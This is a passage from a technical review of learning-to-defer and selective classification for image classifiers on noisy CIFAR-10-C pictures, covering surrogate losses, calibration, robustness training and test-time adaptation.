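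In another CIFAR-10 experiment, they weakened the classifier so that it would leave more errors for the expert to correct. They used a smaller network and left out data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. Its accuracy was 90.5 percent, although the same type of network can reach 96.2 percent. The weakened network was still tested on pictures like those it had trained on. Adding noise to the test pictures, as Dang and colleagues did, also leaves more errors to correct, but it introduces distribution shift.

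### What noise does to each side of the rule

Noise usually lowers $a(x)$. Its effect on $e(x)$ depends on what the expert sees. Suppose noise lowers the classifier's accuracy from 95 to 70 percent in the example above. If the expert sees the clean original, their accuracy on the four classes stays at 95 percent, and asking cuts the loss from 0.30 to 0.22. If the expert sees the noisy picture, asking saves only 0.04 when their accuracy on those classes drops to 85 percent, and nothing when it drops to 75 percent.

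An experiment with an expert unaffected by the corruption therefore builds in a possible gain, but it can still test whether a system finds the pictures on which the expert helps. Dang and colleagues' simulated experts are of this kind, since their answers come from labels that people gave to clean pictures.

An expert who sees only the damaged picture $x$ can't be right more often than the largest $\eta_k(x)$, the probability that the most likely label is correct. A classifier that always chose that label would gain nothing by consulting such an expert. An expert could do better only with extra information, such as the original photograph.

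Training with noise improves how classifiers do on noisy pictures, which shows that ordinary classifiers fall well short of this ideal on them. An expert who sees the same noisy picture may therefore still help.

If the noise is strong enough, neither the classifier nor the expert can recognize the object, but a rule based only on the classifier's confidence will still send the image to the expert. Jitkrittum and colleagues created a similar situation by giving random training labels to 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10. Neither the first model nor the second could learn those classes, but the confidence rule kept sending their images to the second model. Rules that predicted the second model's advantage could learn not to pass them on.

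### How a system learns to defer

Nobody knows $a(x)$ and $e(x)$ for a new picture, so the system has to learn the rule from examples. Each example consists of a picture $x$, its correct class $y$ and the expert's answer $m$. A neural network can't be trained by minimizing the number of mistakes directly, because a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves that number the same, which gives no direction for adjusting them. Researchers therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the count.

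Mozannar and Sontag apply the softmax to the ten class scores and the "defer" score together. If $p_k$ is the resulting value for class $k$ and $p_\perp$ the value for "defer", their surrogate loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log p_\perp(x),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the expert is right and 0 otherwise. The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. The second rewards a high "defer" value, but only on pictures that the expert gets right. After training, the system defers whenever "defer" has the highest value.

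Suppose the network gives a frog picture a probability of 0.30 for "frog" and 0.40 for "defer". If the expert is wrong, the loss is −log 0.30, or 1.20, and training moves probability from "defer" to "frog". If the expert is right, the loss also includes −log 0.40, or 0.92, for a total of 2.12, and training raises both probabilities and lowers those of the other nine classes.

To see why this produces the right rule, average the loss over the possible classes and expert answers for a given picture:

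$$-\sum_{k=1}^{10} \eta_k(x)\log p_k(x) - e(x)\log p_\perp(x).$$

The eleven values must add up to 1, and such a sum is smallest when they are proportional to their weights. The weights add up to $1+e(x)$, so the best values are

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\eta_k(x)}{1+e(x)}, \qquad p_\perp(x) = \frac{e(x)}{1+e(x)}.$$

Both outputs have the same denominator, so comparing them amounts to comparing $\eta_k(x)$ with $e(x)$. If the top class has a probability of 0.70 and the expert's chance of being right is 0.95, the outputs are 0.36 and 0.49, so the system defers. The 0.49 must be divided by 1 − 0.49 to recover the expert's chance of about 0.95. But a badly trained network might output 0.60, and the same calculation would then give an impossible probability of 1.5.

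Adding a consultation cost to the training loss can lower the probability that the classifier learns to give the right class. In the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, each output's weight is the largest cost of any output minus its own cost. If the expert is wrong and consultation adds 0.05, "defer" has a cost of 1.05, each wrong class has a cost of 1 and the right class has a cost of 0. The right class then has a weight of 1.05, and the nine wrong classes have 0.05 each, or 0.45 in total. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the right class a probability of only 1.05/1.50, or 0.70, even when the picture is unmistakable.

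*When More Experts Hurt* (2026) reviews earlier work on this effect, which can make the classifier underfit its training data and tends to get worse as the number of classes grows.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give a version for $J$ experts that puts no weight on the wrong classes. Let $c_j(x,y)$ be the whole cost of asking expert $j$, including the cost of a wrong answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the usual logarithmic loss, their surrogate is

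$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(1-c_j(x,y)\big)\log p_{\perp j}(x),$$

where $p_{\perp j}$ is the value for deferring to expert $j$. With one expert and free consultations, this is Mozannar and Sontag's loss. A wrong answer plus a fee of 0.05 would cost 1.05, so Dang and colleagues divide all expert costs by 1.05 to stay within the scale. This changes the rule slightly, from $e(x)-0.05 > a(x)$ to $e(x)/1.05 > a(x)$.

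With several experts, the system should compare $a(x)$ with each expert's chance of being right minus that expert's cost, and choose the largest. But each additional expert enlarges the shared denominator. Suppose four experts are each right 90 percent of the time, consultations are free, and the top class has a probability of 0.95. The denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.90 = 4.6, and the best outputs are 0.207 for the class and 0.196 for each expert. The order is correct, but a small training error can reverse it. Adding an exact copy of an expert narrows the gap further without giving the system any new information.

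One proposed remedy, PiCCE, rewards only one correct expert per picture. According to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, this lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so the system may stop using a rare specialist. The paper's method keeps the class probabilities separate and uses an independent output to estimate each expert's chance of being right. It did better than the shared softmax in all 36 matched comparisons on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

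### What consistency guarantees

Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that any system minimizing the expected surrogate loss also minimizes the expected deferral loss. The proof assumes that the system can use any function from images to scores, but a real network can represent only some functions and learns from a limited number of examples.

Their experiments with synthetic data show that this can matter. They generated two groups of cases, with an expert who was good at only one, and trained linear models. In 200 trials, the consistent loss did no better than training separate models for the classifier and the expert and comparing their confidence. A variant that ignored the classifier's performance on cases the expert got right beat the separate models by 6.4 percentage points on average. A linear model can't fit both groups, so fitting the one where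 the expert is weak works best.

Mao and colleagues proved a stronger kind of guarantee, which applies to a particular family of models and to training that stops short of the optimum. If the family contains the best possible function, then for the logarithmic loss

$$\text{excess deferral loss} \le \sqrt{2}\,(J+1)\sqrt{\text{excess surrogate loss}},$$

where "excess" means the distance from the minimum. To guarantee a deferral loss within 0.05 of the best with one expert, the surrogate loss must be within about 0.0003 of its minimum. This is a worst-case bound, and a system may do much better than it promises.

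All these guarantees concern expected losses on the kind of data used for training. A rule that was right for every picture would remain right for noisy ones if the relation between pictures and labels and the expert's reliability on each picture stayed the same. But training on clean pictures determines the rule only for clean pictures. Two networks can make the same decisions on all clean pictures and opposite decisions on noisy ones, so consistency provides no guarantee for a rule learned on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C.

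In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) trained systems to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the back of the eye, then tested them on pictures with added Gaussian noise or blur. Two of the systems learned when to defer, and five deferred when their estimated uncertainty was high. Under moderate noise, one of the learned systems did worse on the pictures it kept as it deferred more, because it was handing over pictures it would have classified correctly. Two of the uncertainty-based systems continued to work as intended.

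The same learned system had already learned to defer mostly pictures with glaucoma when the pictures were clean, whether or not it could classify them, so noise was not the only cause. Blur affected most of the systems much less than noise did.

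## Benchmark experiments: what Gaussian noise does to accuracy

Of the 15 main corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise does the most harm to an ordinary classifier. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on clean images. It classified 95.1 percent of the clean test images correctly, but only 47.1 percent of those with Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities. Its next lowest scores were on impulse noise (51.4 percent), glass blur (56.6) and shot noise (60.1). It scored much higher on motion blur (79.1), defocus blur (83.8), fog (88.5) and brightness (93.3).

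In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured error rates for an ordinary ResNet-26 of 21.7 percent at severity 1 and 31.7 percent at severity 2. Dang and colleagues chose severity 2 for their deferral experiment.

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, report accuracy at all five severities. Their model builds on CLIP, a large network that OpenAI trained on captioned web images, and they fitted the remaining parts on clean images only. It is 94.8 percent accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, on four CIFAR-10-C corruptions.

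| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 81 | 67 | 54 | 46 | 40 |
| JPEG | 84 | 77 | 75 | 71 | 66 |
| Motion blur | 91 | 86 | 79 | 79 | 72 |
| Fog | 95 | 93 | 91 | 87 | 74 |

This model's accuracy falls 14 points as σ rises from 0 to 0.04, the level at severity 1. After that, it falls 6 to 8 points for every 0.01 increase in σ. The losses between severity levels are smaller at the top of the scale mostly because σ rises in smaller steps there.

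Gaussian noise greatly reduces accuracy while brightness corruption hardly affects it, even though the noise changes the pictures less. Kireev and colleagues measured the average distance between clean and corrupted pictures at severity 5 and found 5.3 for Gaussian noise and 13 for brightness. The noise distance is slightly less than the 5.5 calculated earlier because clipping removes some of the noise. Researchers have proposed three explanations for why noise does more harm, each with its own test.

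### Reliance on fine detail

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the image, and high-frequency waves alternate from pixel to pixel. In ordinary photographs, the low frequencies are much stronger than the high ones. Gaussian noise has the same average strength at every frequency, so as the noise increases, it hides fine detail long before it hides broad shapes.

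At severity 5, Gaussian noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.10 to each colour value. Averaging a block of 4 by 4 pixels combines 16 independent draws, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.10/4 = 0.025. Taking the difference between two neighbouring pixels increases it to 0.10 × √2, or about 0.14. The noise would therefore have little effect on a classifier that relied on block averages, but would cause many more errors in one that relied on differences between neighbours.

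In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues (2019) tested how networks trained in different ways handle noise of different frequencies. They filtered Gaussian noise to keep only low or only high frequencies, rescaled it to a length of 8, and added it to CIFAR-10 test pictures. Because the noise always had the same length, only its frequencies could affect how well a given network coped. The ordinarily trained network coped better with the low-frequency noise. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or on adversarial pictures coped better than the ordinary one with high-frequency noise.

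That comparison does not establish whether fine detail is the cause, because training with noise may change a network in many ways. Yin and colleagues therefore also put a filter in front of the network. A network trained behind a filter that removes high frequencies did better on high-frequency corruptions and worse on low-frequency ones, although it had never trained on noise. With a filter that removes low frequencies, the network had to use fine detail, and its accuracy fell most on high-frequency corruptions.

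*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a finer test that adds one wave at a time to 1,000 pictures that the network classifies correctly. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while a network trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, was sensitive only to low ones. Reliance on fine detail therefore seems to depend on the training pictures. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarizes earlier work in which ordinary networks were sensitive to everything except low frequencies. These results conflict for low frequencies, but both indicate that CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable to high ones.

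### Outdated statistics inside the network

Many networks, including ResNet-18, use batch normalization to keep their internal values in a stable range. For each internal channel, the network subtracts a mean $m$ and divides by a standard deviation $s$:

$$\hat{h} = \frac{h - m}{s}.$$

During training, the network computes $m$ and $s$ from the current batch of pictures. Afterwards, it uses averages saved from training, which describe clean pictures.

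Noise makes these stored values wrong. For example, the output of a filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour might have a standard deviation of 0.05 (a variance of 0.0025) on clean pictures. Noise at severity 5 adds a variance of 2 × 0.10² = 0.02, which raises the standard deviation to 0.15. The network still divides by 0.05, so the next layer receives values with three times the spread they had in training.

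The direct test is to recompute $m$ and $s$ on the noisy pictures and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Kireev and colleagues cite work by Schneider and colleagues (2020) and by Nandy and colleagues (2021) in which this adaptation made networks more robust to common corruptions. The adaptation needs no labels, but it needs a reasonably large batch of pictures with similar damage, because one picture gives poor estimates of $m$ and $s$.

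Sun and colleagues provide indirect evidence by comparing batch normalization with group normalization, which calculates its statistics afresh from each picture and so has no stored values to become outdated. At severity 5, the network with batch normalization had a significantly higher error rate on almost every corruption, though it did slightly better on clean pictures. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stored statistics.

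Outdated averages can't be the whole explanation for the errors under noise. The ResNet-26 that misclassified 31.7 percent of the pictures at severity 2 used group normalization, which doesn't rely on stored averages. Noise can still distort the network's internal values.

### Closeness to the decision boundary

The third explanation starts from the flat boundary that Ford and colleagues studied. Suppose a clean picture lies on the correct side of such a boundary, at distance $d$. Let $w$ be an arrow of length 1 that points from the boundary straight towards the picture. The noise is $\sigma z$, where $z$ consists of 3,072 independent standard normal draws. Only the part of the noise along $w$ brings the picture closer to the boundary or moves it further away, and that part is

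$$\sigma\,(w \cdot z) = \sigma \sum_{i=1}^{3072} w_i z_i.$$

A weighted sum of independent normal draws is itself normal. Its variance is $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$, which equals $\sigma^2$ because $w$ has length 1. The classifier makes a mistake if this part is below $-d$. If $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below $t$, the error rate $\mu$ is

$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

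where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. This is the general form of the earlier calculation, in which an error rate of 1 percent at σ = 0.1 put the boundary 0.23 from the clean picture.

The formula does not include the number of colour values, but the length of the noise depends on it. In a picture with three colour values, typical noise at σ = 0.1 would have a length of 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary. In a CIFAR-10 picture, noise at the same σ typically has a length of 5.5.

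The formula also predicts how errors grow with severity. For a picture at a distance of 0.10, the classifier would get 0.6 percent of noisy versions wrong at severity 1, 4.8 percent at severity 2 and 15.9 percent at severity 5.

Ford and colleagues showed that real networks roughly follow this formula. For each test picture, they estimated the σ at which the network misclassified 1 percent of the noisy versions, and the distance to the nearest error that an adversarial search could find. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy versions of a panda "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that class, and the search found an error at 0.189.

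Part of the argument holds for boundaries of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the noisy versions of a picture, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of those versions lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors farthest away for a given error rate. At σ = 0.1, if a classifier errs on 1 percent of the noisy versions, at least half of all the noisy versions lie within about 0.23 of an error.

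If closeness to the boundary causes errors on noisy pictures, moving the boundary farther away should reduce those errors. Adversarial training does this by searching for a small harmful change to each training picture and teaching the network to classify the changed picture correctly. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training also helped the network tolerate more noise, and that training with noise increased the distance to the nearest error.

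MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was an exception. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, an adversarially trained network classified 78.2 percent of the images correctly, compared with 96.9 percent for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to turn each pixel black or white, which protects against tiny changes but makes the decision boundary far from flat.

A single flat boundary also can't explain how much accuracy the ordinary ResNet-18 lost. If a classifier gets the clean picture right, such a boundary makes it err on fewer than half of the noisy versions, however strong the noise. So even if the network got every noisy version wrong for the 4.9 percent of pictures it misclassified without noise, its error rate would stay below 0.951 × 0.5 + 0.049, or 52.5 percent. Its measured error rate averaged 52.9 percent, and was presumably well above that at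 severity 5. With ten classes, each picture has several boundaries around it, and together they can cause more errors than one. Outdated statistics may add to the damage, because they distort all noisy pictures in a similar way and could push many of them towards the same wrong classes. The formula is therefore better at explaining where errors begin than how far accuracy falls.

### Training against noise

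The simplest remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the training images. This breaks the benchmark's rule against training on test corruptions, and Kireev and colleagues include it only for comparison. The table gives their ResNet-18 results in percent, averaged over the five severities in every column except the first.

| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
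| Ordinary | 95.1 | 47.1 | 83.8 | 88.5 | 74.6 |
| Noise on every picture | 92.5 | 87.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 80.5 |
| Noise on half the pictures | 93.2 | 90.8 | 86.5 | 78.7 | 85.0 |
| Mild adversarial training | 93.6 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 77.5 | 83.4 |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 76.7 | 84.1 |

Adding noise to half the training pictures nearly doubles accuracy on Gaussian noise and lowers it by about two points on clean pictures. Adding noise to all of them works less well, even on noisy pictures. Kireev and colleagues traced this to the network adapting to one particular strength of noise, which they call σ-overfitting. When they trained a network with noise of σ = 0.05 on every picture and tested it at strengths from 0 to 0.1, its loss was lowest just below 0.05 and higher on both sides, including on clean pictures. Leaving half of the training pictures clean largely prevented this.

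A small share of noisy training pictures may be enough to improve accuracy on noisy test pictures. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, varied the noisy share of the training set from 0 to 100 percent and trained ten networks at each level. On fully noisy test pictures, accuracy rose substantially once 5 percent of the training pictures were noisy, and levelled off at around 10 percent. They generated their own noise, with σ of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so most of it was far stronger than anything in CIFAR-10-C. With salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, a network trained on clean pictures got about 25 percent right at the highest strength. Making 10 to 20 percent of the training pictures noisy raised that to about 91 percent.

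Training with noise does not restore accuracy to its level on clean pictures. Ford and colleagues trained and tested networks at the same σ, which is the most favourable arrangement. Test accuracy was 94.8 percent at σ = 0.025, 90.4 percent at 0.075 and 77.5 percent at 0.15. Even at 0.15, the network classified 99.9 percent of its noisy training pictures correctly, but it did not generalize as well to new ones. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable because the noise has destroyed the information, but these figures don't show how many.

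Adversarial training follows the rule because it uses none of the test corruptions. Its success depends on keeping the changes very small. Kireev and colleagues got the best average over the 15 corruptions when they limited the changes to a length of 0.1, about a fiftieth as long as severity-5 noise. When they instead limited the change to each colour value, a limit of one step on the 255-step scale gave an average of 82.7 percent, but the commonly used limit of eight steps gave 73.8 percent, slightly worse than ordinary training. Earlier researchers had mostly tested networks trained with the larger limits, which may be why many of them concluded that adversarial training doesn't help against corruptions. RLAT, the method in the last row of the table, applies small harmful changes to values inside the network as well as to the pixels.

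Mixed augmentations do better on average. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of a training picture, reached about 87 percent over the 15 corruptions and kept clean accuracy at 95.0 percent. Kireev and colleagues then added a term that rewards consistent answers across altered copies, and combined this with RLAT to reach 89.6 percent, their highest average. At severity 5, this network scored 83.3 percent over the corruptions, compared with 57.9 percent for the ordinary network.

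All the noise and adversarial methods in the table lowered the network's accuracy on fog. Accuracy on contrast also fell, from 76.4 percent to between 58 and 67 percent. This fits the frequency explanation, since a network that ignores fine detail has to rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast disturb.

### Adapting during the test

A system can also adapt its classifier to the pictures it receives in use. Sun and colleagues trained a network both to name the object in a picture and to predict how far the picture had been rotated. The rotation task needs no human labels, because the program rotates the picture itself. When a noisy test picture arrives, the program first takes a training step on the rotation task, which changes the layers that both tasks share, and then names the object.

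In the online version, the changes accumulate from one picture to the next. This cut the error rate on Gaussian noise from 21.7 to 13.8 percent at severity 1, and from 31.7 to 16.8 percent at severity 2. Sun and colleagues proved for a simplified case that a small enough step helps if improving the rotation task also tends to improve the main task. The step does harm if improving the rotation task tends to worsen the main task.

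The online figures come from a favourable setting, in which thousands of pictures with the same corruption arrive one after another. If the corruption in a camera's pictures changes from fog to darkness to noise, the network has less time to adjust to each. Adaptation also takes computing time, since the network has to learn from a picture before classifying it.

Some adaptation methods can make deferral less reliable. TENT, a widely used method, makes a network more certain of its answers. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the network's calibration error tripled as TENT adapted it to the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, so a rule that consults an expert when confidence is low could miss many of the network's mistakes.

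### Large pretrained models

Evidence from Zhang and colleagues is mixed on whether CLIP handles noise better for having learned from far more varied pictures than CIFAR-10 contains. The CLIP model in the opening table averages 57.6 percent accuracy on Gaussian noise, about ten points more than the ordinary ResNet-18, but on fog it scores 88.0 percent to the ResNet's 88.5. A small network trained with some noise beats CLIP on Gaussian noise by more than 30 points.

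The comparison puts CLIP at a slight disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues studied concept bottleneck models, which add a layer meant to make decisions readable. CLIP turns the picture into a list of 512 numbers, the added layer converts these into scores for concepts that a person can inspect, and a last layer chooses a class from the scores. One of the three models uses pieces of training pictures as concepts, and the other two use words or phrases. On ImageNet, at severity 3 and averaged over ten corruptions, the three models scored between 45 and 53 percent. A simple classifier placed directly on CLIP's numbers scored 56.7 percent, so adding the readable layer made the classifier somewhat less robust.

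In these experiments, Gaussian noise was the harshest of the ten corruptions for all three models on ImageNet and on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. At severity 5, it cut accuracy on ImageNet from 70–76 percent on clean pictures to 5–9 percent, and accuracy on CUB fell to 3–8 percent. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise was the harshest corruption for the model in the table at severities 1 to 4, but at severity 5 a regular grid of missing pixels reduced accuracy to 23 percent, compared with 40 percent for noise.

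Zhang and colleagues also measured the noise's effects inside the model. On CIFAR-10 with severity-5 noise, the list of numbers CLIP produced for a picture still pointed in a similar direction to the clean one, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 would mean the same direction). Yet the highest-scoring concept changed in 99 percent of the pictures. One reason, similar to the problem with batch normalization, is that the model divides each concept score by its spread on clean pictures. That spread can be as small as 0.00003, so tiny shifts become large ones.

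This amplification probably isn't the main cause of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. A second concept model, which lacks the step that makes the spread so small, scored 82, 67, 53, 46 and 40 percent at the five severities of Gaussian noise. The first model scored almost the same, which suggests that much of the useful information was already lost by the time CLIP produced its 512 numbers.

The 2026 results don't establish a current record for CIFAR-10-C. Zhang and colleagues used only four of its 15 main corruptions, and Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested on their own noise. Kireev and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 89.6 percent across all 15, but that result dates from 2021 and comes from a small network, so it is better treated as a baseline than as the highest accuracy possible.

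### How much is left for an expert to correct

At a consultation cost of 0.05, the ceiling on the gain from consulting is 0.95 times the classifier's error rate. For the ordinary ResNet-18, Gaussian noise on the test pictures raises this ceiling about tenfold, from 0.047 to 0.50. Training with noise on half the pictures lowers the ceiling on noisy test pictures to 0.087, which removes most of that increase.

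At severity 2, consulting could raise the ordinary ResNet-26's accuracy by at most 0.30, and online adaptation reduces that limit to 0.16. To show that consulting is worthwhile, a deferral study would therefore need to compare its system with a classifier trained on some noisy pictures, which is easy to train and doesn't need to consult anyone.

Such a comparison would favour retraining only where the designer knows what damage to expect. The network trained with noise on half its pictures misclassifies 21.3 percent of foggy pictures, compared with 11.5 percent for the ordinary network. Although this training leaves an expert little to do in noise, it raises the ceiling on what an expert could contribute in fog from 0.11 to 0.20.

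## Abstention experiments: whether a classifier knows when noise has misled it

The upper limits on what an expert can contribute assume that the system hands over exactly the pictures its classifier gets wrong. A real system has to guess which pictures those are, usually from the classifier's confidence. Selective classification experiments test that guess without an expert. The system withholds the classifier's least confident answers, and researchers measure the accuracy of the rest.

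### Calibration and ranking

A classifier's confidence can fail in two separate ways. It can be poorly calibrated, meaning too high or too low for how often the classifier is right, or poorly ranked, meaning that mistakes get as much confidence as correct answers.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

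$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{share right}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $b$. The table shows an invented classifier on 1,000 noisy pictures. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the pictures in a bin have the same confidence.

| Confidence | Pictures | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
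| 0.80 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. The classifier is overconfident in every bin, but bins with higher confidence also have higher accuracy.

Suppose an expert is always right, and each consultation counts as a loss of 0.25, compared with 1 for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, the system should ask whenever the classifier's chance of being right is below 0.75, which is true of the first two bins. A system that treats the classifier's confidence as its chance of being right asks only about the first bin. It classifies the 300 pictures in the middle bin itself, at an expected loss of 0.40 each instead of 0.25. Any fixed confidence threshold has this weakness, including the rule "ask below 0.5 confidence" that some deferral experiments use as a baseline.

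The overconfidence does not affect a rule that hands over the least confident 20 percent of pictures. The rule picks the 200 pictures in the first bin, which contain 120 of the classifier's 315 mistakes, and it would pick the same ones if every confidence were corrected.

Now suppose the classifier were right on 68.5 percent of the pictures in every bin. Its overall accuracy would be the same, but its confidence would no longer indicate which answers were more likely to be right. Handing over the 200 pictures with the lowest confidence would catch 63 mistakes, as many as a random choice would on average. The threshold of 0.75 would also fail, because it would keep 800 pictures that should all go to the expert.

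The AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5. The classifier in the table scores 0.72.

### Calibration on corrupted pictures

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019), the standard reference on calibration under distribution shift, found that calibration worsened as corruptions became more severe. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) cites it for a related problem with temperature scaling, the most widely used way to correct confidence. Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 brings the scores closer together and lowers the confidence. Researchers usually choose $T$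 on clean pictures, so it corrects the classifier's overconfidence on those pictures. If noise makes the classifier more overconfident, the same $T$ is too small.

Minderer and colleagues (2021) reported that calibration still declined under shift in recent networks, but less than in earlier ones. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) cites this work as evidence that a model that is well calibrated on familiar data can still have considerable calibration error under shift.

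Some newer networks are underconfident instead. Cattelan and Silva found that, among 84 ImageNet classifiers, the ones with poor ranking tended to have this problem. They suspect the cause is training with soft labels, such as "90 percent frog" instead of "frog", but have not established this.

### The selective classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with an oracle that declines every wrong answer before it declines a right one. If the classifier's accuracy on all pictures is $a$, the oracle's accuracy at coverage $c$ is

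$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a,\\[2pt] a/c & \text{if } c > a.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the classifier gets 60 of 100 pictures right. At 80 percent coverage, the system answers 80 and declines 20. The oracle declines only wrong answers, so 60 of its 80 remaining answers are right, or 75 percent. No system built on this classifier can do better at that coverage. A real system that declines 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones gets 55 of 80 right, or 69 percent. The selective classification gap is the difference between these two accuracies, here about 6 percentage points.

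Rabanser and Papernot prove that five sources of error together limit how large the gap can be:

- Some pictures are ambiguous, so that even the best possible classifier would sometimes be wrong about them.
- The network may be too simple to come close to the best possible classifier.
- The confidence scores may put the pictures in the wrong order.
- A finite test set gives imprecise figures. With 10,000 pictures, a standard bound puts a measured accuracy within about 1.4 points of its true value 95 percent of the time.
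- The remaining source covers practical imperfections, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift.

The five are not cleanly separable. A larger network, for instance, often improves both its answers and their order.

The oracle is also a harsh standard because it uses information about which answers were correct. If strong noise leaves the classifier with exactly a 60 percent chance of being right on every picture, no ranking is better than any other, and accuracy stays at 60 percent whatever the system declines. At 80 percent coverage, the oracle would still reach 75 percent, a gap of 15 points that no better ranking could close.

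Rabanser and Papernot pooled the 15 main CIFAR-10-C corruptions at each severity and plotted accuracy against coverage for three severities. The curve fell farther below its oracle as severity rose. They found the same on Camelyon17, where the classifier has to detect cancer in tissue images from a different hospital than its training images. They conclude that under shift, abstaining no longer isolates the easy pictures, and that selective classifiers become confidently wrong.

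Pooling the corruptions may account for part of the gap on CIFAR-10-C. Suppose a classifier gives 0.8 confidence to many noisy pictures and many brightened ones, but is right on half of the noisy pictures and four fifths of the brightened ones. It may rank its answers very well within each corruption, yet in the pool its mistakes on noisy pictures have the same confidence as its correct answers on brightened ones. Uneven calibration between corruptions therefore leads to poor ranking when they are pooled. A test on one corruption at one severity, like that of Dang and colleagues, avoids this problem, but it would arise for a camera used in changing conditions.

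### Whether rescaling can improve the order

Many calibration methods apply the same increasing function to every confidence score. They can reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) to almost zero, but they do not change the order of the scores, so at any given coverage the classifier abstains on the same images as before.

Temperature scaling is a less simple case, because it changes the raw scores before the softmax. If $z_1$ is the highest raw score, the confidence at temperature $T$ is

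$$s_T = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq 1} e^{(z_j - z_1)/T}}.$$

With two classes, the sum has a single term, so confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores. Changing the temperature then cannot change the order of examples by confidence. This applies to Camelyon17, where the only classes are cancer and no cancer.

With three classes, changing the temperature can change which picture has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of one picture with raw scores −2, −3 and −3 and another with 0, −0.1 and −3. The first has the higher confidence at $T=1$, 0.576 against 0.512, but the second has the higher confidence at $T=3$, 0.428 against 0.411. As the temperature rises, the first picture's two moderately close classes come to matter more than the second picture's single very close one.

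Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare, since two pictures have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the pictures stay swapped beyond the crossing. Moving from $T=1$ to $T=3$ therefore reverses every pair whose crossing lies in between, and only an experiment can show how many pairs that is.

Experiments have given different results on whether temperature scaling improves how well a network ranks its predictions by confidence. On clean CIFAR-100 images, Rabanser and Papernot found that it consistently lowered the ECE of three networks but left their gap to the oracle largely unchanged. Cattelan and Silva scored ranking on a scale from 0 for the oracle to 1 for a random order. EfficientNet-V2-XL, one of their most troublesome ImageNet networks, scored 0.44. Choosing the temperature for good calibration improved this to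 0.35, and choosing it for good ranking improved it to 0.20. VGG16, an older and less accurate network, scored 0.18 before and after.

The two results are compatible if temperature helps only when something in training has distorted the scores. Temperature can also reorder inputs by confidence far more on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, than on CIFAR-10, with 10, because each ImageNet confidence depends on the scores of 999 other classes.

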